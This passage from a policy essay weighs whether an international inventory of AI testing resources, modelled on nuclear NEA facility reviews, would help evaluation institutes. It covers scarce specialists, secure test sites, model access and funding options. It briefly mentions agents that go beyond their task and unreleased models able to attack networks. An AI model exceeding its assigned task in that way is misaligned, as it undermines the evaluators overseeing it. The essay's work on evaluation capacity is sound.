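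The hardest people to replace combine AI skills with expertise in another field. To judge whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon, an evaluator has to know which steps usually go wrong in a laboratory. Cyber tests need people who can attack a network and can tell when an agent has gone beyond its task. An evaluator may need a security clearance to know whether an answer about nuclear weapons is correct. Clearance takes time and often excludes foreign applicants. An institute's total headcount does not show how many people it has in each of these fields. If it has only one or two in a field, a single resignation could stop its work on that subject.

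The other resources also depend on staff. An institute can rent more chips at short notice, but it can't bring in extra people who already know its systems. After the July incident, people from several AISI teams had to put aside their usual work to investigate what had happened and rebuild the test environments.

The American institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), looks more fragile. It has been known as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), but AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) mentions a Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, which is probably its new name. In November 2026, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) described it as tiny, with no permanent leader, and reported that it had stopped publishing its research. Its staff were reporting to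 the White House, which raised concerns about their independence. The institute may still be able to test models, but other countries gain little from unpublished results.

Governments can try to increase the supply of experts by funding research outside their own institutes. The Alignment Project, through which AISI and its partners do this, had £27 million and was supporting 60 projects by February 2026. Some of the researchers it funds may later join an institute, but in the meantime a university team with a grant cannot easily drop its work to test a new model when a developer offers one.

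### What countries already share

The main international forum is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States (AISI, 2026). AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* reports that the network narrowed its focus to the science of evaluation when it changed its name. The United Kingdom coordinates the network, according to Digital Watch's *Global network strengthens AI measurement and evaluation*.

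Its members ran joint testing exercises in November 2024, February 2025 and July 2025. One tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry, reports that Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led this exercise and that Australia contributed experts from its national science agency.

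The third exercise tested agents and covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) says the EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran the cybersecurity tests. According to AISI, the members wanted to improve the science of testing agents and work towards common practice. The exercise resembles those in which nuclear analysts compare their computer codes. It helps institutes get more from their existing resources, but it does not pay to maintain their teams or test environments.

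The published lists of participants in the language and agent exercises include all ten of the network's members except the United States. The US centre, CAISI, did however host the members in San Diego in December 2025 to discuss automated testing. NIST (2026) reported that the preliminary consensus there reflected many of CAISI's own efforts, and that CAISI would continue to advocate for US interests in the network.

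Some agreements between two countries go further. In April 2024, the British and American institutes agreed to test models together, share research and access to models, and allow experts to move between them. The agreement covered model access and expert staff, two of the scarcest things an institute needs, but it did not stop the White House from asking developers to withhold models from the British in 2026. AISI's more recent statements with Australia and Germany are about collaboration on research and good practice.

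Software is easier to share, because one institute can use it without taking it away from another. AISI's testing framework, Inspect, is free to use, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that several other national institutes and independent evaluators have adopted it, including some in the United States. In June 2026, AISI also released parts of the software behind its evaluations. A new institute can therefore start with much better tools than AISI had in 2023, although it still needs chips to run them and people to interpret the results.

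Partial lists of resources also exist. The European Union supports testing and experimentation facilities in several member countries, where companies can try out AI products for farming, health care, manufacturing and cities in realistic conditions. Testing a farm robot this way is a different task from containing an unreleased model that can attack computer networks. National research clouds list the computing time that researchers can apply for. The research group Epoch AI publishes a dataset of large computing clusters around the world, which helps show who has the chips but not whether a testing institute could use them.

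None of these arrangements appears to keep a cross-country list of the secure test environments, specialist staff and compute for testing frontier models, or to flag the ones at risk. The international network comes closest, since its members control many of these resources, but its published work is mainly about how to test. If another government had wanted to know who could run a dangerous cyber test while AISI's tests were on hold, it would probably have had to ask the institutes one by one.

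## Would an international inventory of AI testing resources help?

Nobody appears to have proposed an international inventory of AI testing resources modelled on the NEA reviews, in which experts name the sites, teams and machines that countries may lose. But researchers and governments have proposed several related ideas, and one can build a case for an inventory from their arguments and the nuclear record.

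### What others have proposed

Most of the proposals are for new institutions. CFG, a European think tank, proposes a budget of €35 billion over three years for a "CERN for AI", named after the physics laboratory that European countries run together. CFG's *AI Preparedness* describes a jointly governed institution that would train models and advance safety research. *Enhancing International Cooperation in AI Research*, by Zhang, Lawrence and colleagues, argues for a multilateral research institute, and PYMNTS summarises a Canadian proposal for a joint international AI laboratory.

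The usual reason given is dependence on other countries. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Blueprint for Multinational AI Development* (2025), the United States controls about 75% of the world's AI compute, China 15% and the European Union 5%, so mid-sized economies probably cannot develop frontier models alone. Researchers at Uppsala University (2026) worry that Europe gets its strongest cyber capability from a private company, under a licence that a foreign government can revoke.

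*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) suggests that several states could develop and maintain a shared computing cluster for safety research. Some of this research needs a great deal of compute, and partners could trust results more easily if they all trusted the machine. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) suggests that companies could also pool compute, to test faster and to help smaller laboratories. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box* (2025) instead favours a decentralised platform that would standardise how outsiders get access to models and test them.

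A few proposals come closer to an inventory. In the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published by the Dutch government, nine governments and nine companies agreed to create a public repository for the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations. The repository could also hold testing protocols and tools. According to *Computation as a National Resource*, the OECD set up a task force of about 30 people to measure each country's computing capacity. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) recommends specialist contact points that countries could call in an emergency. With all three in place, an official could find out which tests exist, how much computing capacity a country has and whom to call, but not which testing teams are likely to break up soon.

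### The argument for an inventory

The argument needs six premises:

1. Some of the resources for testing AI are scarce.
2. Several countries need the same ones.
3. Without joint action, countries will lose some of them or never build them.
4. Governments lack the information to see this.
5. A list would lead to funding.
6. Publishing the list would do little harm.

When the CSNI asked a group to look at facilities, its members already agreed that countries shared the same research needs and might not keep enough of that research going. For AI, both points are still open to dispute.

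#### Are the resources scarce?

Some AI testing resources are clearly scarce. For about two months after its July 2026 incident, even AISI lacked a suitable environment for its most dangerous cyber tests. *AI Governance Needs an Internet-Style Network, Not a Global Overseer* (Komaitis, 2026) argues that too few institutions can test frontier AI independently, and that a few companies control much of the compute, expertise and access.

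This claim is weakest for ordinary chips. A government can rent them, and it needs none of its own to test a closed model through the developer's service. Many evaluations also need little computing power. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, examined twelve evaluation projects concerning Africa. In one, a team led from Barcelona used a single consumer-grade graphics chip to test how well AI models read fetal ultrasound scans from five African countries. The African hospitals supplied the scans but neither designed the study nor analysed the results. Adan and colleagues conclude that the hospitals lacked expertise, institutional capacity and authority over the evaluation, rather than hardware.

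Chips also lose value during negotiations. Suppose a cluster costs €10 million and loses 30% of its value each year. After 16 months, the time it took to arrange the SETH project, it would be worth about €6.2 million. After four years, the length of an average joint project, it would be worth about €2.4 million. A large reactor rig, by contrast, can still be very expensive to replace after twenty years, which is much of the reason for rescuing it.

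So reviewers should leave ordinary chips out of the inventory. They might include such chips if they are at a secure site that developers trust with unreleased models, because that security and trust would be hard to replace.

The trust needed to gain access to models may be the tightest limit on outside testing. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that outside evaluators often get limited access to models, limited information and little time. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) found no international standard for such access and described decisions about it as ad hoc. Governments can also restrict access. The European AI Forum, which campaigns for home-grown AI, describes a US export-control directive that forced Anthropic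 to suspend access to two models for all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States. A country could therefore fund every site and team in an inventory and still have no access to new models.

The reply is only partly convincing. Hurel and colleagues, whose project had support from Google, say that developers restrict access because of security concerns. If so, a site with a good security record may obtain models that other sites cannot, and spending on the site also improves its access somewhat. But in September 2026 the White House asked developers to withhold models from AISI, and Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, quotes the explanation as "Because they're American companies". No improvement to a British test site would have met that objection. Reviewers could at most record which developers supply each site and until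 when, so that governments can see how many of their tests depend on the same two or three agreements.

#### Do several countries need the same ones?

Cavanaugh and Camilleri count institutes like AISI in ten other countries. Germany decided in June 2026 to create one, and four cities are competing to host it (Wählisch 2026, *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries*). The European Commission plans to build its own capacity to evaluate advanced models before they reach the European market (Breached.Company 2026). If these bodies take on dangerous cyber and biological tests, they will look for the same few kinds of specialist and the same kind of isolated site.

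Organisations can want the same specialists without wanting answers to the same questions, and AI has no agreed list of open safety questions for ranking a site or a team. The 2001 NEA group could work through about 97 topics because engineers had studied the relevant accidents for decades. Answers about AI also tend to go out of date. If researchers show that one model cannot help a beginner make a dangerous pathogen, somebody still has to test the next model.

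Whoever draws up the inventory also decides whose concerns it covers. In the international network's July 2025 test of agents, Kenya's institute contributed new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation. Adan and colleagues found that the lead institute ran these tasks and that the scoring used its instruments. Automated scoring was least reliable for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Kenya had people who could notice the errors in Kiswahili, but it had little control over the scoring.

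However, countries can begin without a complete list of questions. The signatories of the Paris Declaration singled out the misuse of models for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and the loss of control over autonomous systems. Experts could start with questions about these risks and record which countries want each one answered, instead of averaging everyone's priorities into one score. But neither the United States nor China signed the declaration, so the governments with the most influence over the leading developers have not accepted even this short list.

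#### Would countries lose some resources, or never build them?

The best evidence for this premise concerns short-term funding. All twelve projects that Adan and colleagues studied ran on time-limited resources. IrokoBench, a set of tests in African languages, relied on five short-term sources of compute, each requiring a separate application. None of the projects documented a lasting combination of dedicated compute, a permanent team and a mandate of several years. Kenya's institute has the team and the mandate but, on the public record, no dedicated compute. Adan and colleagues conclude that project funding can pay for a good evaluation but is poorly suited to maintaining the capacity to do the next one. Joint projects are similarly poorly suited to keeping a rig available between programmes.

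Public testing of AI is growing. The US centre, CAISI, had run more than 40 evaluations by the time it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, having already signed with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*. Ten of the 29 nuclear facilities whose fate is known had closed by 2021, but nobody has documented similar closures among AI testing sites, so the danger of losing them remains mostly a forecast.

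Companies also own much of the best equipment and employ many of the best people, and they will keep both for their own reasons. They sometimes check one another, as in 2025, when OpenAI and Anthropic each ran internal evaluations on the other's public models. Governments might therefore leave the expensive work to the companies and spend money on reviewing the results.

An inventory can include resources that companies own. Framatome owned the PKL test facility, but the countries that shared the cost of its tests could influence the programme and analyse the measurements themselves. AI evaluators would need similar rights in a developer's laboratory. Otherwise, as Komaitis warns, regulators would have to rely on evidence from the companies they oversee. Reviewers should therefore list a company's resource only if outsiders can choose the tests and publish the results.

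The premise is stronger for resources that nobody has built yet. A small country may need an isolated site for dangerous tests only a few weeks a year, and its government will find it hard to justify building one for so little use. Several small countries could share a site and keep it busy.

#### Do governments lack the information?

Adan and colleagues ran into this problem when they tried to work out from published reports which of the network's ten members had run the models in its three joint exercises. The report on the first exercise named only the leaders' roles. For Canada and Kenya, they found no documented run in any exercise. They could not tell whether these countries had been unable to run the models or had agreed to do other work, which an official deciding whom to fund would want to know.

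The heads of the ten institutes presumably know much more than the published reports contain, and they can call one another. Any formal arrangement would also take resources. CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* notes that collaboration requires staff time and capacity, and possibly money, and recommends that the network choose goals worth the effort.

This is a good argument against a long catalogue but a weaker one against a short list. If ten institutes each kept five entries, and each entry took two hours to update every three months, the updates would take 400 hours a year in total, or about a quarter of one full-time job. Phone calls between directors also do little for countries outside the network, or for the officials planning Germany's institute.

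#### Would a list lead to funding?

SETH is the best precedent because the CSNI called for the project on the 2001 group's advice and fifteen countries joined. Members of the AI network have also committed money when they agreed on a purpose. At their first meeting, they pledged US$11 million for research on safeguards against fraud and non-consensual deepfakes, according to the Center for AI Policy's *CAIP Celebrates the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024). That is more than twice the budget of SETH's first phase.

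Listing a facility was neither necessary nor sufficient for its survival. PUMA recovered without an NEA project, and SPES never got one because Italy would not support it. Besides being listed, SETH needed a committee that could call for a project, staff who could draft an agreement, and owners ready to propose one. The AI network has no published procedure of this kind. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* reports that the network's members committed to the science of measurement, but it does not mention any commitment to rescue test sites.

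A list could still help by making a request for money more specific. Brundage, in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, thinks the biggest obstacle to a CERN for AI is the lack of a detailed plan. CFG's version would cost almost 1,900 times as much per year as the initial budget the NEA's planners suggest for ATHENA. A ministry could far more easily consider five named resources, each with an owner, a price and a date when its funding ends. The list would help only if it reached people with a budget and the power to approve the request.

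#### Would publication do little harm?

Since 2001, the NEA has published the names of facilities at risk of closure, apparently without harming them. Much of what an AI inventory would contain is already public, because institutes announce their work and some of their leaders are well known.

In an AI inventory, unlike the nuclear one, the most useful entry is also the most sensitive. An entry might show that the only cleared team of its kind has three members and a contract that ends in March. A company that learned this could hire all three before a committee had met to discuss it, and a foreign intelligence service could use the same entry to choose a target. Hurel and colleagues call the computing infrastructure behind evaluations a high-value target, and give it their top rating for the danger of stolen credentials and of intruders who keep their access. They also warn that attackers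 can use even low-level access for reconnaissance.

Reviewers could reduce the harm by publishing only what applicants need, such as the kinds of test a site can run and how to apply. They could share the names of staff, the security arrangements and the risk of closure only among institutes. The public part would give developers little help in poaching staff, since they already know most of the specialists they would like to hire. A list that also labelled each site's risk of closure would be unsafe to publish.

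An international list would also omit some of the most capable teams, because governments resist pooling national-security work. Under a framework that President Trump ordered in June 2026, American agencies can have up to 30 days' access to a new model and evaluate it with classified benchmarks (Campus Technology, *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* warns that countries building shared infrastructure on top of national systems may have to reveal sensitive details of those systems to adversaries.

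Omitting a team from the inventory would matter less if its country will not let anyone else use it or see its results, because other countries already have to plan as though it did not exist. The inventory would understate the world's testing capacity, but it could still accurately show what its readers can use.

### How long tests, sites and teams last

Reviewers would also have to decide what counts as a resource. A set of test questions is the easiest thing to list, but it can become outdated quickly.

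Mazeika and colleagues (2025) introduced the Remote Labor Index, which tests AI agents on real freelance projects that clients had paid for. The score is the share of projects in which the agent's work is at least as good as a human professional's. In October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported a score of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*).

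The index still has room to measure improvement, since the best model fails at more than half of the projects. But the best model's odds of success (successes divided by failures) rose about 27-fold in 13 months. If they kept rising at the same rate, the best score would pass 90% in roughly ten more months, and the index would be much less useful for telling the leading models apart. Progress may well slow or speed up, so this is only a guide to the pace.

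Some reactor rigs have lasted for decades. PKL was in use by 1981 and closed in 2024, and a project at PANDA runs until 2030.

The comparison exaggerates the difference because it sets a rig against a single test. PKL lasted because its owner rebuilt parts of it and its team kept thinking of new experiments. The Remote Labor Index is more like one series of experiments at PKL, and some of those series also stopped being informative once researchers had largely answered their questions. In AI testing, the closest counterparts of the rig are the secure site and the team, whose members can replace old tests with new ones.

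This is a reason to list people and secure sites rather than particular tests. Tests belong in a repository such as the one the Paris signatories want, where a user can see when each test was written and which models have already mastered it. Tests that contain hazardous details are an exception, because only a few people can write them and nobody should publish them. Reviewers could list these under the team that holds them.

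Testing sites and teams can also become inadequate or unavailable. As the July incident at AISI showed, a site that is secure enough for one generation of models may be inadequate for the next. A team can disappear faster than a test rig, since its members can leave at a few months' notice. The NEA's gaps of six and fourteen years between full reviews would therefore be far too long for an AI inventory. An institute would need to check its entries every few months and after any serious incident.

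### The 2001 template applied to AI

The 2001 NEA group's template, which covers safety significance, existing knowledge, need for a facility and threat of closure, also works for AI with a few changes.

Questions answered for earlier models have to be asked again for each new one, so reviewers should ask whether existing tests can answer them for the newest models, instead of whether knowledge is sufficient. They should also record who can use each resource, which the NEA's risk labels never covered, and how quickly someone could replace it. The inventory should leave out the 2001 group's cut-off of US$1 million because it would exclude a two-person team with a rare language or skill.

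All three entries below are invented, including their costs and dates.

| | Secure site for unreleased models | Cleared biology evaluation team | General-purpose chip cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| What do evaluators need to find out? | Whether a new model can break into well-defended networks | Whether a new model would help a beginner make a dangerous pathogen | Nothing specific; many fields use it |
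| Safety significance | High | High | Depends on the user |
| Can existing tests answer this for the newest models? | No | Only in part | Not applicable |
| Is this kind of resource needed? | Yes | Yes | Chips are, but not these ones |
| Could someone replace it within three months? | No | No | Yes, by renting |
| Is it at risk within a year? | Yes, funding ends in nine months | Yes, two of its five members plan to leave | Yes, its grant ends in six months |
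| Who can use it? | All ten institutes in the network; two developers send models | The host country and one ally | Any registered researcher |
| Cost per year | €4 million | €1.5 million | €10 million |
| **Does it qualify for joint funding?** | **Yes, if the developers renew their agreements** | **Only from the two countries that can use it** | **No** |

The cluster doesn't qualify for rescue because its users can rent chips elsewhere, even though it costs the most and has the least time left. If some users can't afford this, it makes more sense to pay for their computing time than to rescue the cluster. Adan and colleagues recommend that developers and cloud providers offer such access on renewable multi-year terms.

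The secure site comes closest to PANDA in 2001, because it helps answer an open question, has no quick replacement and already has users abroad. Besides providing isolation, it lets the evaluators who control it keep their questions from the developer. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that current ways of giving outsiders access to models do too little to protect evaluators' secrets in particular. If the host paid half of the cost, the other nine members would each pay about €220,000 per year. But the case for funding the site depends heavily on the two developers' participation. If both withdrew, the site could test only models that had already been released, and the partners might reasonably refuse to pay.

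The biology team has an equally strong safety case but can't support a ten-country project, because eight of the ten countries could not see its detailed results. The host and its ally could fund it under a bilateral agreement. Money may come too late to keep the two people who plan to leave, so some of it would be better spent on trainees with security clearances, who could learn the work before the two go. If the other eight countries want this ability, they need a second team that can share its findings with them. Reviewers could record the lack of one as a gap, as the 2007 group did for questions without a suitable facility.

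### Three kinds of list

An inventory's usefulness depends on who reads it and how they can act on what it lists. It could be public, shared only among the institutes, or linked to a fund.

| | Public catalogue | Confidential watch list | List tied to a fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it does | Describes resources | Also ranks them and flags risks | Also triggers decisions about money |
| Who reads it | Anyone | Testing institutes | Governments that pay in |
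| What it needs | Owners who check their entries; common terms | Secure communication; a contact in each institute; frequent updates | A budget; rules for spending it; willing hosts and developers |
| Where it could sit | OECD, or the Paris repository | The international network of institutes | A group of willing network members, or the EU for its own sites |
| Main weakness | Readers cannot see what is at risk | Outsiders cannot check it | Slow and difficult to set up |

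#### A public catalogue

A public catalogue would resemble the NEA's database of more than 700 nuclear research facilities. It would most help newcomers to AI testing. Partnership on AI's *Closing the AI Assurance Divide* (2026) notes that methods for assessing whether AI is trustworthy have developed mainly in advanced economies. A government elsewhere could use the catalogue to find a site that accepts foreign users, or a team that works in its language.

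The compilers would first have to define their terms. Hurel and colleagues found that organisations and countries describe levels of access to a model differently, so "full access" at one site might differ from "full access" at another. The OECD would be well suited to host the inventory, since it is the NEA's parent organisation and has already tried to measure national compute. The Paris signatories could also add the inventory to their repository at little cost, although they would have to invite countries and companies that did not sign.

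#### A confidential watch list

Institutes could use a confidential watch list to warn one another that a team was about to break up or that a site had stopped running some of its tests. If AISI had recorded its July 2026 pause on such a list, another institute could have offered to take over an urgent evaluation. The international network is the obvious host for the list, because its members run many of these resources and already work together. They would need a protected channel, but *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) predicts that institutes will need secure systems for sharing information anyway.

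The members would have to decide who can see which information. IAPS's *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* proposes core members with full decision-making powers and associate members with access to "select shared resources". If a watch list used these tiers, the countries with the fewest resources could be unable to see which resources were in danger. The United States might also hold back information, since CAISI has said that it will advocate for American interests in the network.

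The inventory would also create a conflict of interest, because the United Kingdom coordinates the network and AISI would probably be one of the largest entries. The 2001 NEA group had similar conflicts, but it at least published its criteria and reasons. The Cato Institute (2026) objects that the American framework for evaluating models keeps its criteria and trusted partners secret, so outsiders cannot verify the results. The network could meet part of this objection by publishing its criteria and the number of entries at risk each year, and by barring institutes from rating their own resources.

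#### A list tied to a fund

Only the third kind of list would ensure that the premise about funding holds, because governments would agree in advance on a budget, a template like the one above and a vote on the entries that qualify. The main reason to agree in advance is speed. SETH took 16 months to arrange, and the best score on the Remote Labor Index rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in less time than that.

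The NEA discourages free-riders by withholding results from non-participants for up to three years after a project ends. The fund could not do the same, because the tested models would be obsolete by then, and it would be irresponsible to keep a warning about a dangerous model from other countries for even a few months. Governments that pay could instead receive guaranteed days at the site and a say in which tests are run, while everyone received the urgent findings.

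No existing body is ready to run such a fund. In *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which the Finnish president's office published, leaders asked UN members to explore a new institution that could set standards and enable verification. OpenAI and Anthropic also want an international body to oversee AI development, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog*. Either body might run a fund one day, but countries would first have to agree on much harder questions, such as when to slow AI development.

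A few network members could start sooner with a single site. A sum similar to the US$11 million that the network's members pledged in 2024 would cover the partners' half of the hypothetical secure site for about five years. The few members starting the site would still need a host government willing to pay the other half and at least one leading developer willing to send its models there.
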